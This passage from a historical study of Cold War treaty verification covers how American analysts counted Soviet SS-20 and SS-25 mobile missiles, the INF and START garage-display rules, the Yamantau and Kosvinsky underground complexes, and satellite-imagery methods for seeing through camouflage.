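Missilery.info is not an official record, and it dates the end of testing to December 1974, while American analysts dated it to April 1976. Still, the SS-16 was probably on duty at Plesetsk throughout the dispute, in much smaller numbers than McClure alleged. The deployment was legal when it began, but the Soviet Union breached SALT II by keeping the missiles there after signing it. Concealment did not hide the bases or the number of launch positions, but for about ten years it kept analysts from confirming that the missiles were there.

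### Counting garages

The SS-20 was easier to count because the Soviet Union built distinctive garages for it. By October 1976 analysts had found 68 new buildings under construction at three old missile sites. These included garages with eleven bays, probably for van trucks, and garages with three bays for MAZ-543s. Others had a single bay large enough for a launcher, and some of these had a sliding roof. NPIC thought crews might be able to launch from inside them in an emergency.

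Like silos, the garages stayed in one place and took months to build. They also stood on sites that analysts had been photographing for years. By mid-1980 NPIC had identified 27 SS-20 bases and expected them to have 246 single-bay garages, or about nine each. A later CIA summary gave totals of 38 bases and 345 garages.

Analysts could check the total number of garages against shipments from a factory in Bryansk that made the sliding-roof sections. By mid-1980 they estimated it had shipped sections for at least 245 to 273 garages. This agreed well with the 246 expected at the bases, although gaps in coverage meant the factory had probably made more.

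The vehicles were much harder to find. In the same reporting period, analysts saw a launcher or a similar resupply vehicle inside only three open garages. They also observed ten field exercises. In one, three launchers or resupply vehicles stood under camouflage with eight support vehicles, about half a kilometer from their base. By then analysts had identified 31 permanent training areas, many with revetments, so they had some idea where to look when crews left their garages.

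The Soviets dispersed mobile missiles in the forest mainly to protect them from attack. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States became better at finding these missiles than most outside experts believed, partly by intercepting radio signals and mapping the routes such heavy vehicles could use. Many of the results remain secret, so it is hard to say how well these methods worked. A treaty monitor, by contrast, needed to know how many launchers existed but not where each one was on a given night.

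Counting garages gave a good estimate of the number of launchers but not a definite number, because some garages might be empty and a country could keep extra launchers elsewhere. The count also did not show how many spare missiles were in storage.

### The better-hidden SS-25

The SS-25, a mobile ICBM, first flew in February 1983. Soviet crews had launched it 15 times by the end of 1984, but analysts still had not identified its launcher or canister. They attributed this to effective Soviet camouflage. They had identified the SS-16's canister four months after that missile's first flight, and the SS-20's in the same month as its first flight.

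Analysts learned about the launcher from its traces. NPIC's *Probable SS-X-25 Mobile ICBM Signature* (1984) describes four clearings and possible jack imprints in the snow, farther apart from front to rear than those of the SS-16. Analysts judged from these marks that a large canvas-covered object they had seen there was probably an SS-25 launcher. Later, melted snow on part of a garage roof suggested that a launcher was inside.

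Analysts also found a base before the missile arrived. By the end of 1984, builders at Yoshkar-Ola had finished the exteriors of nine single-bay garages, the usual number at an SS-20 base. Although Soviet crews could hide the new launcher during tests, the Soviets built its bases to the familiar layout.

In 1987 Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had violated SALT II by hiding the link between missile and launcher during tests, and had broken the Interim Agreement by using old SS-7 missile sites to support the SS-25.

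### Opening the garage roofs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned the SS-20 and other ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side had to declare its bases and the number of missiles and launchers at each. Until it destroyed these missiles and launchers, it could keep them only at declared sites or in transit between those sites.

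Inspectors checked the declarations between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. The inspecting side had to give at least 16 hours' notice before its team arrived in the country. Once the team named a site, the host had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving and nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

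The treaty did not ban the SS-25, whose bases were an obvious place to hide SS-20s. Each side could therefore ask the other to display the missiles at a base for road-mobile ICBMs. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages and move the missiles, on their launchers, into the open without any concealment. The missiles had to stay there until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time.

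This gave satellites a window of at least six hours, and the United States could time a request so that a satellite would pass over during that time. But if cloud hid a base 60 percent of the time, the average Robert Perry gave for the Soviet Union, six displays with one optical pass each would produce only two or three clear pictures. Radar satellites could help with the rest.

American inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s. The first stages of the two missiles looked similar, so the inspectors needed to check that no SS-20s were leaving the factory disguised as SS-25s.

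The right to request displays was limited to three years and ended on 1 June 1991. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed that July, restored it in a different form but did not take effect until December 1994, so for three and a half years neither side could require the other to open its garages.

START allowed mobile ICBMs but required each side to declare where it based them. Up to ten road-mobile launchers could share a restricted area of no more than 5 square kilometers, with only enough garages for the declared number. The launchers could train and hide in a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers. The host now had to begin a display within 12 hours of a request and continue it until 18 hours after the request. Each side could request seven displays a year, including displays of rail-mobile missiles and heavy bombers, but no more than two at the same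 base.

The treaty also settled the old argument about test ranges by banning concealment there, including hiding the link between a missile and its launcher. But it allowed cover at ICBM bases and in deployment areas, because mobile missiles were of little use if they could not hide from an attack.

A display could not reveal a secret base, and twelve hours was enough time to drive an extra launcher into the forest. However, the declarations made cheating easier to prove, because any launcher based outside the declared areas was a violation, and the monitor did not need to know the total number. START also required a unique number on every missile built for a mobile launcher. An inspector who found the same number at one base and later at another would know that the missile had moved, which no satellite picture of a sealed canister could show.

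## Deep underground facilities at Yamantau and Kosvinsky

Under START the United States could ask Russia to open the roof of a missile garage, but no treaty let it inspect the inside of a mountain. In the late 1970s Soviet workers began tunneling into two peaks in the Urals, Yamantau in the south and Kosvinsky about 600 kilometers to the north. American satellites photographed Yamantau for years, and the images left little doubt that something large was being built there. But in 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces said he had no idea what it was for.

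### What a tunnel leaves outside

Rock hides the layout of the rooms, the equipment in them and usually their purpose, but not the entrance, which has to be wide enough for machinery, or the road or railway leading to it. Large underground works also need power lines, openings for fresh air and exhaust, and housing for the workers. Anything that gives off heat below ground, from a diesel generator to a data center, has to release it outside.

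The excavated rock, or spoil, is the hardest of these signs to avoid. Broken rock takes up roughly half as much space again as solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. If builders dig rooms with a floor area A and an average height h, they therefore produce a heap of about

V = 1.5 × A × h.

An analyst can roughly estimate the size of the rooms by measuring the heap of excavated rock. Builders may use some of the rock for roads or carry it off by train, which makes the estimate too low, and some of the rock comes from access tunnels rather than usable rooms, which makes it too high.

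Spoil is visible in satellite images even in remote places. One annotated image from NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, marks the heap from a test tunnel on Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. Analysts can sometimes also follow the stages of the work. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* describes hardened portals, newly paved roads and heavy traffic at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site in Iran. It concludes that the builders have moved from digging to fitting out the interior, but pictures of the outside cannot show what they are installing.

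A facility's purpose can be hard to judge even when its buildings are above ground. In 1981 the Soviet Union began building a large facility on a mountaintop near Dushanbe, in Tajikistan. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, considered an anti-satellite laser or radio-frequency weapon the best fit and a space surveillance station somewhat less likely. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Army thought the evidence was too thin to judge. The site turned out to be Okno, a station whose telescopes track satellites.

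### Bunkers disguised as laboratories

In the late 1970s and 1980s a US Air Force team, the Special Studies Group, looked for Soviet camouflage and deception around targets that mattered to American war planners. James Bruce, a retired CIA officer, describes one of its discoveries in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2020). The Soviet Union had been building deep underground facilities since the late 1940s, including wartime headquarters for the top leadership near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow. From above, both sites looked like research and development centers. In the early 1980s the group worked out their actual purpose by comparing ten years of pictures and looking for changes and oddities.

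Bruce does not describe the oddities, though large amounts of excavated rock at a supposed laboratory would be an obvious example. His account of the group also rests on the word of one specialist, who spent half his career on foreign denial and deception. The Air Force group may have confirmed the purpose of sites that other analysts had long suspected. When Lewis discusses Sharapovo in *The Mineshaft Gap*, he cites a 1971 NPIC report whose title already connected hardened facilities near Moscow with central command.

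According to the 1985 estimate, national and regional leaders had possibly as many as 1,500 relocation sites. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, wrote that American presidents had given some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons if the leadership was dead, but that Soviet leaders would not delegate that power (Blair 2014). If an American strike killed the Soviet leaders, nobody else would have had the authority to retaliate, so they dug bunkers in which they might survive.

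### How big Yamantau is

Yamantau is the highest mountain in the southern Urals, at 1,640 meters. Mezhgorye, the closed town that serves the site, lies about 30 kilometers southwest of the summit. It combines two military settlements, Beloretsk-15 and Beloretsk-16, which Ukrainska Pravda (2022) places 20 kilometers apart. According to Lewis, work on the site began in 1978. The town dates from 1979.

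Work on the complex continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1996 The New York Times reported that a railroad, a highway and thousands of workers served the site, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *No Answers on Russian Urals Complex*. A leaked CIA report from March 1997, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Building New Underground Nuclear Command Posts*, described satellite pictures that showed the development of a "deep underground complex" and new construction at each of the support areas above ground. Analysts could see the surface work, but they would have had to judge the growth of the tunnels from signs such as excavated rock.

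Published estimates of the size differ enormously. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, told the House in September 1997 that the facility inside the mountain was as big as the city of Washington (Congressional Record, 1997). The New York Times had compared the complex to the area inside Washington's Beltway, which is several times larger than the city. Lewis quotes a much smaller 1998 estimate from General Eugene Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, of "millions of square feet available for underground facilities".

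Estimating the spoil, or excavated rock, is one way to check these claims. Ten million square feet is about 0.93 square kilometers. With ceilings 5 meters high, rooms of that total area would produce about 7 million cubic meters of broken rock, or 700,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters. Removing it in 15 years would take one truckload every 11 minutes, day and night. That is a huge job but possible, especially with a railroad. The city of Washington covers about 177 square kilometers, and rooms with that total area would require a truckload every four seconds. Weldon's comparison and the newspaper's probably describe the whole site, including the surface, and only Habiger's figure is believable for the rooms.

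Weldon also gave the closed city's population as 65,000, close to the 1996 New York Times report of 30,000 workers in each of the two settlements. Mezhgorye had 17,352 residents in the 2010 census, so either most of the workers had left by then or the earlier figures were too high.

The depth comes from a single source, Blair (2003), *We Keep Building Nukes For All the Wrong Reasons*. Blair reports that in the late 1990s senior American officers responsible for nuclear targeting gave him diagrams and notes that put the center about 3,000 feet (900 meters) directly below the summit. The terrain makes this plausible. A room at that depth would be about 725 meters above sea level, higher than Mezhgorye at 560 meters, so builders could have reached it through a nearly level tunnel from the side of the mountain, without sinking a deep shaft.

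### Questions to Moscow

State and Defense Department officials said in April 1996 that the United States had watched the site for more than ten years and that successive administrations had failed to learn its purpose. When reporters asked, Russia's Defense Ministry said it did not tell foreign media about facilities built for the country's security.

In May 1997 Weldon met the ministers of atomic energy and natural resources, a deputy defense minister and a senior general of the General Staff, and asked them about the project. He told the House that each of them knew of it but referred him to President Boris Yeltsin. In July he sent Yeltsin a three-page letter in Russian, and by late September he had received no reply. President Bill Clinton had supposedly raised the subject with Yeltsin a year earlier, also without result.

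Russian officials gave contradictory explanations at various times. Most of the purposes below come from Weldon's speech or from the 1996 New York Times report, which The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* (2020) quotes.

| Purpose | Who named it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ore mine | The general running the project, 1991; other Russian officials | Weldon's speech; one newspaper report |
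| Food store and shelter | The same general, 1992; other Russian officials | Weldon's speech; one newspaper report |
| Store for Russian treasures | Present or former Russian officials | One newspaper report |
| Dump for nuclear materials | Present or former Russian officials | One newspaper report |
| Wartime bunker for leaders | Present or former Russian officials; American targeting officers; Russian journalists | One newspaper report; Blair's diagrams; a 2022 press investigation |
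| Nuclear command post | American specialists | Speculation in one newspaper report |
| Secret production plant | American specialists | Speculation in one newspaper report |

According to Weldon, in 1993 and 1994 a regional intelligence officer would no longer explain the project and called it a state secret. Weldon did not say how he learned of any of these answers.

### Which explanation has the most support

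Yamantau is most likely a leadership shelter. This is the only explanation that both Russian officials and American officers have given, and it fits the bunkers at Chekhov and Sharapovo and the Soviet fear of losing the leadership in a first strike. In 2022 the Russian newspaper Sobesednik listed Yamantau among President Vladimir Putin's bunkers, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

The evidence is still weaker than it looks. Blair's diagrams came from senior officers of the command that Habiger led until 1998, yet Habiger said publicly, "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there." He may have been protecting a secret, or the officers may have partly guessed when they drew the diagrams. Aviation Week's *Deep Subject* quotes a similar admission: "We don't know exactly what it is."

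The second explanation is that Yamantau is a command post. This overlaps with the first explanation, because leaders in a shelter would want to give orders. Blair considered Yamantau more of a shelter because its communications were fragile. He said the quartz in the mountain interfered with radio signals from inside, so the center depended on cables and outside transmitters that a nuclear attack could destroy. This account also relies on what the targeting officers told him.

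Storage ranks third. A bunker for long stays would need a great deal of food, so the general's 1992 answer may have been true but incomplete. Food storage is less convincing as the main purpose, since food does not need 900 meters of rock above it. Nuclear waste might benefit from deep burial, but the only sign of a nuclear dump is one item in a newspaper's list.

Production has the least support of the four proposed uses. A factory would take in raw materials and ship out products, and nobody has reported such traffic. The railroad could have carried it, but could equally have served the construction.

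The mining story fits the visible signs well, because a mine also has portals, spoil, a railroad and a workers' town. The main arguments against it are that the general gave a different answer a year later and that a closed military town is an odd place for an ordinary mine. An analyst could look for ore leaving by train or for a processing plant nearby, but this would only rule a mine in or out, not distinguish a shelter from a command post.

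Nothing published by late 2026 has settled the question. Lewis writes that the site appears to be abandoned, but his only source is the 1998 interview in which Habiger spoke of continuing activity. Blair expected the center to open soon after 2003. Mezhgorye was still a closed town in 2021, with an estimated 15,697 residents. In November 2020 Putin said that Russia had nearly finished an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling its nuclear forces. The War Zone suggested that this might be Yamantau, but it could equally be a new site.

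Leaked documents can show the inside of an underground facility, which satellite pictures cannot. *Russia's underground nuclear missile sites mapped in leak* (Euromaidan Press) reports that the Danish news organization Danwatch and Germany's Der Spiegel found hundreds of detailed blueprints of missile bases among millions of Russian procurement files. Defense officials were still attaching sensitive plans to public tenders as late as mid-2024, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Similar blueprints of Yamantau would probably reveal more about its purpose than another decade of satellite pictures.

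### Kosvinsky and the dead hand

The evidence about Kosvinsky, a 1,519-meter mountain in the northern Urals, is more specific. In the leaked 1997 report, the CIA called the site a "nuclear-survivable, strategic command post" and judged that it appeared to give Russia the means to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Blair wrote in 2003 that American targeting officers regarded Kosvinsky as the most important part of Russia's wartime command system. By his account, the center is protected by about 1,000 feet (300 meters) of granite and can reach distant forces through the rock by very-low-frequency radio.

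The radio claim is physically reasonable. The strength of a radio wave in rock falls to 37 percent over a distance of about

δ = 503 √(ρ/f) meters,

where ρ is the rock's electrical resistivity in ohm-meters and f is the frequency in hertz. For hard, dry rock of 10,000 ohm-meters and a signal at 20,000 hertz, δ is about 356 meters. About 43 percent of the signal's strength would remain after 300 meters of such rock, but only 8 percent after 900 meters. Depth alone could therefore explain some of the trouble at Yamantau that Blair put down to quartz. Wet rock would weaken the signal much more. Blair was also probably wrong about the granite, since Kosvinsky consists mainly of pyroxenite and dunite, which are different rocks.

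Kosvinsky is reportedly linked to Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike after an attack has killed the leadership, which Americans often call the "dead hand". On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the launches were a test of Perimeter. The interval would be consistent with a rocket broadcasting a launch order and a missile launching in response.

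The War Zone, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman, describes the procedure. Officers in a deep bunker watch three lights, which show whether they have received authority in advance, whether the leadership is dead, and whether a nuclear strike has been confirmed. If all three come on, the officers launch rockets that transmit the order by radio to the missile forces.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system is. The Moscow Times (2020) repeated reports that it would trigger launches automatically. Blair called it semi-automatic in 2003, although he wrote that the rockets could launch nearly the whole missile force without human intervention. According to The War Zone, Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic system.

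Perimeter's link to Kosvinsky is plausible but depends heavily on Blair. The War Zone places the system's officers inside the mountain, but Perimeter began operating in 1984 and Kosvinsky was unfinished until at least 1996. Perimeter's first control center must have been elsewhere, or in a part of the mountain that opened early. The dates fit Blair's account, in which the system originally used radio stations near Moscow and Kosvinsky later made up for their growing vulnerability.

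Kosvinsky's role as a command post is better established than its role in Perimeter, because both the CIA and Blair's contacts described it as a command post. But they were all American officials and may have relied on the same intelligence. Lewis compares Kosvinsky with Raven Rock, the Pentagon's backup headquarters in Pennsylvania, but this adds little because he cites a 1999 book by Bill Gertz, a reporter known for publishing leaked intelligence.

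Russia's own statements do not help establish what work was done at the sites. In April 1996 an officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces said the Forces were "not building nor extending nor modernizing any site in the Urals". Less than a year later the CIA reported construction at Kosvinsky. Another agency may have been doing the work, in which case the denial was accurate but misleading.

### Why the secrecy broke no rule

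The arms treaties limited missiles, launchers, bombers, warheads and missile defenses, but not bunkers. They banned deliberate concealment only where it impeded verification of those limits. Moscow could therefore build bunkers in secret without breaking a treaty. American officials said in April 1996 that Yamantau did not violate any of the treaties.

Neither government had much reason to seek a limit on bunkers. To verify one, inspectors would have needed to learn the entrances, depth and communications of the other side's wartime headquarters, which are the details an attacker would most want to know. The United States had its own bunkers to protect, including one for Congress that it kept secret until The Washington Post revealed it in 1992.

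Activity inside the mountain could still have violated a treaty. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, banned producing germ weapons anywhere. The production theory mattered despite its weak support because it was the only common explanation that could have involved a serious treaty violation.

Yamantau caused trouble in Washington mainly because of American law. Before Congress would approve aid for dismantling Russian nuclear weapons, the White House had to certify that Russia was not pursuing military projects beyond its needs. Officials argued in 1996 that the complex was no reason to cut off the aid. The following year, after the CIA report leaked, unnamed defense officials asked how Russia could claim it lacked the money to dismantle weapons while paying for bunkers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Government Puzzled But Not Worried About Russian Bunkers*.

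The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, replied that money spent on tunnels was not going into new missiles. Kozaryn's *Russians Still Digging Bunkers* reports that Bacon called the bunkers defensive and pointed out that the United States also had hardened structures for its leaders. The House was harsher in its defense bill that June, accusing Russia of a "deception and denial policy" over Yamantau. It complained that American officials had shown Russian diplomats around Cheyenne Mountain, the underground command center in Colorado, and received nothing comparable in return.

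## How American analysts saw through concealment

At Yamantau, American analysts could measure the construction outside the mountain without learning what was inside. They did much better with missile sites, because the Soviet Union built large numbers of them to a few standard plans. An analyst who knew the plan could recognize a site from a few of its parts, so hiding only some parts was not enough to conceal it.

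### From search to measurement

Analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) began by searching the film. One Hexagon frame covered about 17,000 square kilometers, so photographing the whole Soviet Union once took some 1,300 frames, even without overlap or cloud. When new film arrived, analysts first checked the places that somebody urgently wanted to know about, then went through the rest more slowly. In unfamiliar areas, railroads were a good place to start, because long-range missiles were too big to travel far on most Soviet roads.

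When analysts found a site, they checked older pictures of the same spot. If a clear picture from an earlier month showed no site, they "negated" the site for that date. Work must then have begun between the last picture without the site and the first that showed digging. Rechecking the older pictures also revealed things that earlier analysts had missed.

To identify a site, analysts compared its layout with layouts they already knew, which meant counting the main structures and measuring the distances between them. They could measure lengths and widths directly once they knew the scale of the picture, but heights took some geometry. On level ground, an object's height is

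h = s × tan(e)

where s is the length of its shadow and e is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 20 degrees, an error of 2 meters in the shadow makes an error of only 0.7 meters in the height. At 60 degrees the same slip costs 3.5 meters, so pictures taken under a low sun were the most useful.

The other method was stereo. Later Corona satellites carried two cameras, one tilted 15 degrees forward and the other 15 degrees back. The top of a tall object shifts relative to its base between the two views, and if the shift is p, the height is

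h = p / (2 × tan 15°) = 1.87p.

A 2-meter error in measuring an object's shift between the two images of a stereo pair produced a 3.7-meter error in its height. Stereo was less precise than measuring a long shadow, but it worked on slopes and under a high sun, and it let analysts see that a painted shape was flat.

Neither method was much help inside a silo. With the sun at 45 degrees, sunlight reaches only 5 meters down the wall of a shaft 5 meters across. This is one reason limits on depth were harder to check than limits on width.

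### Checking pictures against other evidence

Finally, analysts compared the picture with other evidence. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Smith lists intercepted communications, telemetry from test flights, readings from sensors that detected explosions, and the power of radar transmitters. More evidence did not always bring agreement. Smith finds no disputes among the agencies in their 1959 estimate of Soviet missiles, when they had little data, but by October 1964, with far more, they were arguing over how many intercontinental missile sites the Soviet Union had deployed.

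A dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air defense missile, shows how analysts could combine two kinds of evidence. According to the State Department paper reprinted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, American observers concluded in 1973 and 1974 that an SA-5 radar had probably tracked long-range missiles during test flights. The ABM Treaty banned testing air defense radars as part of a missile defense. A photograph doesn't show what a radar is tracking, so the evidence presumably came from the radar's signals. But turning the SA-5 into a missile defense would have required extensive, visible changes to its other components, and the Americans saw none. The tracking stopped shortly after the United States complained.

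By the late 1970s photographs alone identified less, so this kind of checking mattered more. Perry (1977) wrote in *Breakout Warning*, a top secret study for the American arms control agency, that photographs could no longer settle whether an aircraft was a strategic bomber. They also could not distinguish an intercontinental missile from a similar one that lacked a booster stage, as with the SS-16 and SS-20. Perry thought that intercepted communications, defectors and spies were probably the only feasible sources for early signs of production.

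### Five launch sites near Novosibirsk

The method worked well at Novosibirsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's declassified report *ICBM Complex, Novosibirsk, USSR* (1964) describes a missile complex in a bend of the Ob River, about 28 kilometers north of the city. The analysts used satellite photographs taken between December 1960, when there was no sign of the complex, and February 1964.

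A branch railroad ran north from the main line to a support base of 127 buildings, then on to a loop where crews could move loads from trains to road vehicles. Roads with wide turns led from the loop to five launch sites. The wide turns and the transfer point suggest long, heavy loads, but a factory for large machinery might have both.

Analysts could be much more certain about the launch sites. At each of the three sites with above-ground missile pads, the pads were 980 feet (299 meters) apart and faced almost due north. A long building where crews prepared missiles stood 800 feet behind the right-hand pad, and at two of these sites it measured 170 by 125 feet. The other two launch sites had silos spaced 180 feet (55 meters) apart. The analysts repeatedly listed barracks of about 110 by 30 feet and 140 by 45 feet, both at the support base and beside the launch sites.

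None of these measurements was secret in itself, and a commander could have hidden any one of them, but together they were very hard to explain as anything else. If each of four features appeared by chance at one in ten ordinary industrial sites, and the features were independent, all four would appear together at one site in 10,000. They are not fully independent, since any site that handles long loads needs wide turns, so the true odds are less extreme. Even so, pad spacings at three sites would be very unlikely to match to within a few feet by chance.

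The analysts mentioned no nets, paint or false trees. Housing and other support buildings stood 0.8 to 1.6 kilometers from the launchers, although the Missile Troops' Bulletin of 1961 told builders to keep workers' housing at least 2 to 3 kilometers away. Some of these buildings may have been permanent barracks, but at one silo site the number of support buildings fell from about 35 in December 1962 to 19 by early 1964, apparently because construction workers were leaving.

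A group of 21 buildings, including the largest and tallest in the complex, stood across a gully from the support base. Tracks led to them, but the analysts did not recognize the layout and labeled the place "unidentified activity".

### Dating a site before it was finished

Because the analysts had a series of pictures, they could date most of the launch sites quite closely.

| Launch area | Type | Last picture without the site | First picture with the site | State in February 1964 |
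|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pads | December 1961, road only | April 1962 | Complete |
| B | Silos | December 1960 | December 1961 | Complete |
| C | Silos | April 1962 | July 1962 | Half built |
| D | Pads | September 1962 | November 1962 | Complete |
| E | Pads | December 1962, road only | February 1964 | Complete |

At two of the sites, the road was built first, so analysts who saw a new road with wide turns and nothing at the end of it knew where to look next. The December 1961 pictures already showed the support base and Area B, but nobody identified them until the following summer. Because the old film had been kept, analysts could go back to it and find what they had missed.

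Area C is the best example of classifying a site early. In February 1964 its excavation was still open, and the analysts could see the positions of the silos and control bunker clearly enough to assign it to the same type as the finished Area B. A few months later the builders would have filled in the excavation and buried much of this evidence. A roof over the silos after that could have hidden later changes, but the analysts would still have had the picture of the open excavation.

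Analysts could predict the next construction step more reliably than its timing, because the pace of work varied. Area B was in an early stage of construction in December 1961 and a late stage a year later, whereas Area C was only about halfway along 19 months after analysts first saw it.

American analysts never saw Area E under construction. It went from a road to a finished site in the 14 months between two usable pictures, so they classified it from its completed layout. They would have lost more information from such a gap at a silo site, where more of the work ends up underground. If an excavation stays open for 12 months and satellites have a one-in-four chance of a clear picture each month, the chance of missing the open phase completely is 0.75 to the twelfth power, or about 3 percent. In a program of 50 such excavations, analysts would probably miss the open phase of at least one,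 but they would almost never miss it for a large share of them.

Analysts who knew a design could also notice what was missing. In 1964, CIA's *Soviet Type IIIA ICBM Sites* reported two new facilities, at least one of them possibly electronic, apparently at a test range. Analysts looked for both at operational silo sites of the same type and found neither, but noted that those sites might not be far enough along to have them yet. A decade later, NPIC analysts used the same approach to identify new SS-16 and SS-20 bases, partly from altered rail-to-road transfer points and new long-range radio equipment.

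### The silos that looked like launchers

The method's hardest test came in 1973, when analysts saw crews digging more silos at several Soviet launch sites. The silos had an unfamiliar design, and analysts called them "III-X". If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the Interim Agreement's ban on new fixed launchers within about a year of signing it.

Moscow said the structures were hardened launch-control posts from which officers would fire the missiles in nearby silos. The explanation was plausible, but a control post built to survive a nuclear attack has much in common with a launcher.

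On 19 July 1973 Philip Odeen of the National Security Council staff warned Henry Kissinger that William Colby and Carl Duckett of the CIA wanted to see him before that day's SALT meeting. According to Odeen (1973), in *SALT Intelligence*, the CIA had spent several days studying the Soviet claim that the silos were control posts, not launchers. It asked whether anything could verify the claim, what the Soviets could do to rule out using the silos as launchers, and whether the Soviets could identify them as control posts in a way that Americans could check early in the 18 to 24 months of construction. The CIA's answers are still secret.

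The third question mattered most because a satellite could photograph a shaft's fittings only until the door was installed. If all of the roughly 150 silos in Robert Perry's count had held missiles, they would have added about 9 percent to a Soviet force of roughly 1,600 land-based launchers.

Analysts could not tell from the number of new silos, 150, whether they were for launch control or for extra missiles. Leaving out the oldest missiles, the Soviet Union had about 1,400 silo launchers, or nine or ten for each new silo. Soviet silos usually stood in groups of six to ten with a shared control post, so launch control would have required roughly 150 new silos. Secretly adding one missile to each group would have required about the same number.

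The two governments discussed the silos in the Standing Consultative Commission during 1975 and 1976. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner for most of that period, ranked the case second in importance, after the SA-5 radar, among the eight his side raised. As the talks went on, the United States obtained more intelligence and concluded that the silos did serve launch control. It closed the case in early 1977 but said it would keep watching for any reason to reopen it.

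The State Department paper does not specify what the new intelligence was. It could have been pictures of equipment going in, intercepted communications or a human source. The Heritage Foundation still included the silos in its list of alleged Soviet violations, and argued that ambiguities in the agreement reflected Soviet plans for weapons then in development, not accidents of negotiation.

On the whole, the outcome supports the analysts. They found the silos during construction, noticed that the design was different, and did not treat a suspicion as proof. But the United States took more than three years to resolve the question, while each silo took at most two years to build. If the Soviet explanation had been false, many of the launchers would have been ready before the Americans could prove it.

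### What infrared and radar add

Most camouflage is designed to fool the eye, and it can also work against ordinary black-and-white photographs, which record roughly the light that people see. Sensors that use other wavelengths can expose it, although each has weaknesses.

Color-infrared film records light just beyond visible red. Healthy leaves reflect about half of this light but only about a tenth of green light. Many green paints look like leaves to the eye but absorb the infrared. Living plants appear bright red on the film and such paint appears dull blue or purple, so a painted truck in a meadow stands out. Cut branches can also be detected, because they reflect less infrared as they dry out. Some Corona and Hexagon missions carried short lengths of this film.

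In 1961 the Bulletin recommended two defenses, living plants and a pigment that reflects infrared as leaves do. The method is of little use in winter wherever the leaves have fallen. Modern sensors that divide light into many narrow bands make leaves harder to imitate, because the paint has to match them in every band.

Thermal infrared has much longer wavelengths, and objects give it off themselves, so a thermal sensor works in the dark. It can detect a warm engine under a net or a heated building under a painted roof. But the camera has to be sharp enough. If a warm object fills only a fraction f of one picture element, the measured temperature rises by only about

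f × ΔT

where ΔT is the difference between the object and its surroundings. Take a truck of 36 square meters that is 10 degrees warmer than the ground. In a picture element 100 meters on a side, it raises the reading by less than 0.04 degrees, which is lost in the natural variation of the landscape. In elements of 4 meters, it shows up plainly.

Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. Insulation weakens an object's heat signature, and around dawn and dusk many objects briefly reach the same temperature as the ground and disappear from thermal images. Crews can also light decoy fires. Real fires can mislead analysts too. In 1975 American officials investigated reports that the Soviet Union had tried to blind some of their satellites, possibly with lasers. The State Department paper attributes the incidents to a series of large fires at broken natural gas pipelines.

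Analysts used melted snow as a crude sign of heat long before they had good heat sensors. In ordinary photographs of Novosibirsk, they noticed that snow had melted in disturbed ground at a possible maintenance facility.

Imaging radar sends out its own radio waves and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It can also separate objects at the same fineness from any distance, as long as the signal is strong enough. Along the line of the beam, the smallest separation it can distinguish is

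c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the pulse. A pulse that spans 600 megahertz gives 25 centimeters.

The NRO tested a radar satellite called Quill in December 1964 but did not launch an operational one until 1988. During the SALT years, therefore, cloud could still hide Soviet crews from American satellites.

Plastic and cloth let most of a radar signal through, but wire mesh blocks waves much longer than its openings. The wire nets described in the Bulletin have openings of 5 or 10 centimeters, so much of a 3-centimeter radar wave would pass through and return an echo from the missile trailer beneath, while a 24-centimeter wave would mostly bounce off. Longer waves work better through trees because leaves scatter the shorter ones, so a monitor would want radar at both wavelengths.

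A solid metal roof stops either. Radar is also easy to fool with false echoes. A three-sided metal corner with edges of length a returns an echo as strong as a target with an area of

σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²

where λ is the wavelength. At 3 centimeters, a corner with half-meter edges appears as large as 290 square meters, brighter than many trucks. It does not have the shape of a truck, so a sharp radar picture can expose it.

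Radar can also help against crews who clean up between passes. If a satellite returns to almost exactly the same position, software can compare the echoes from the two passes and detect surface changes far too small to appear in the image, such as tire tracks in loose soil. Wind, rain and fresh snow also disturb the surface and can make the comparison useless.

A crew can defeat any one of these sensors, but the methods differ and some of them conflict. A metal roof that blocks radar still looks like a roof in a photograph, and a plastic screen that imitates leaves does little against radar. To hide from all four kinds of imagery, the crew has to build the right cover, keep it cool and blend it with living plants before the first satellite passes.

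### The specialists in deception

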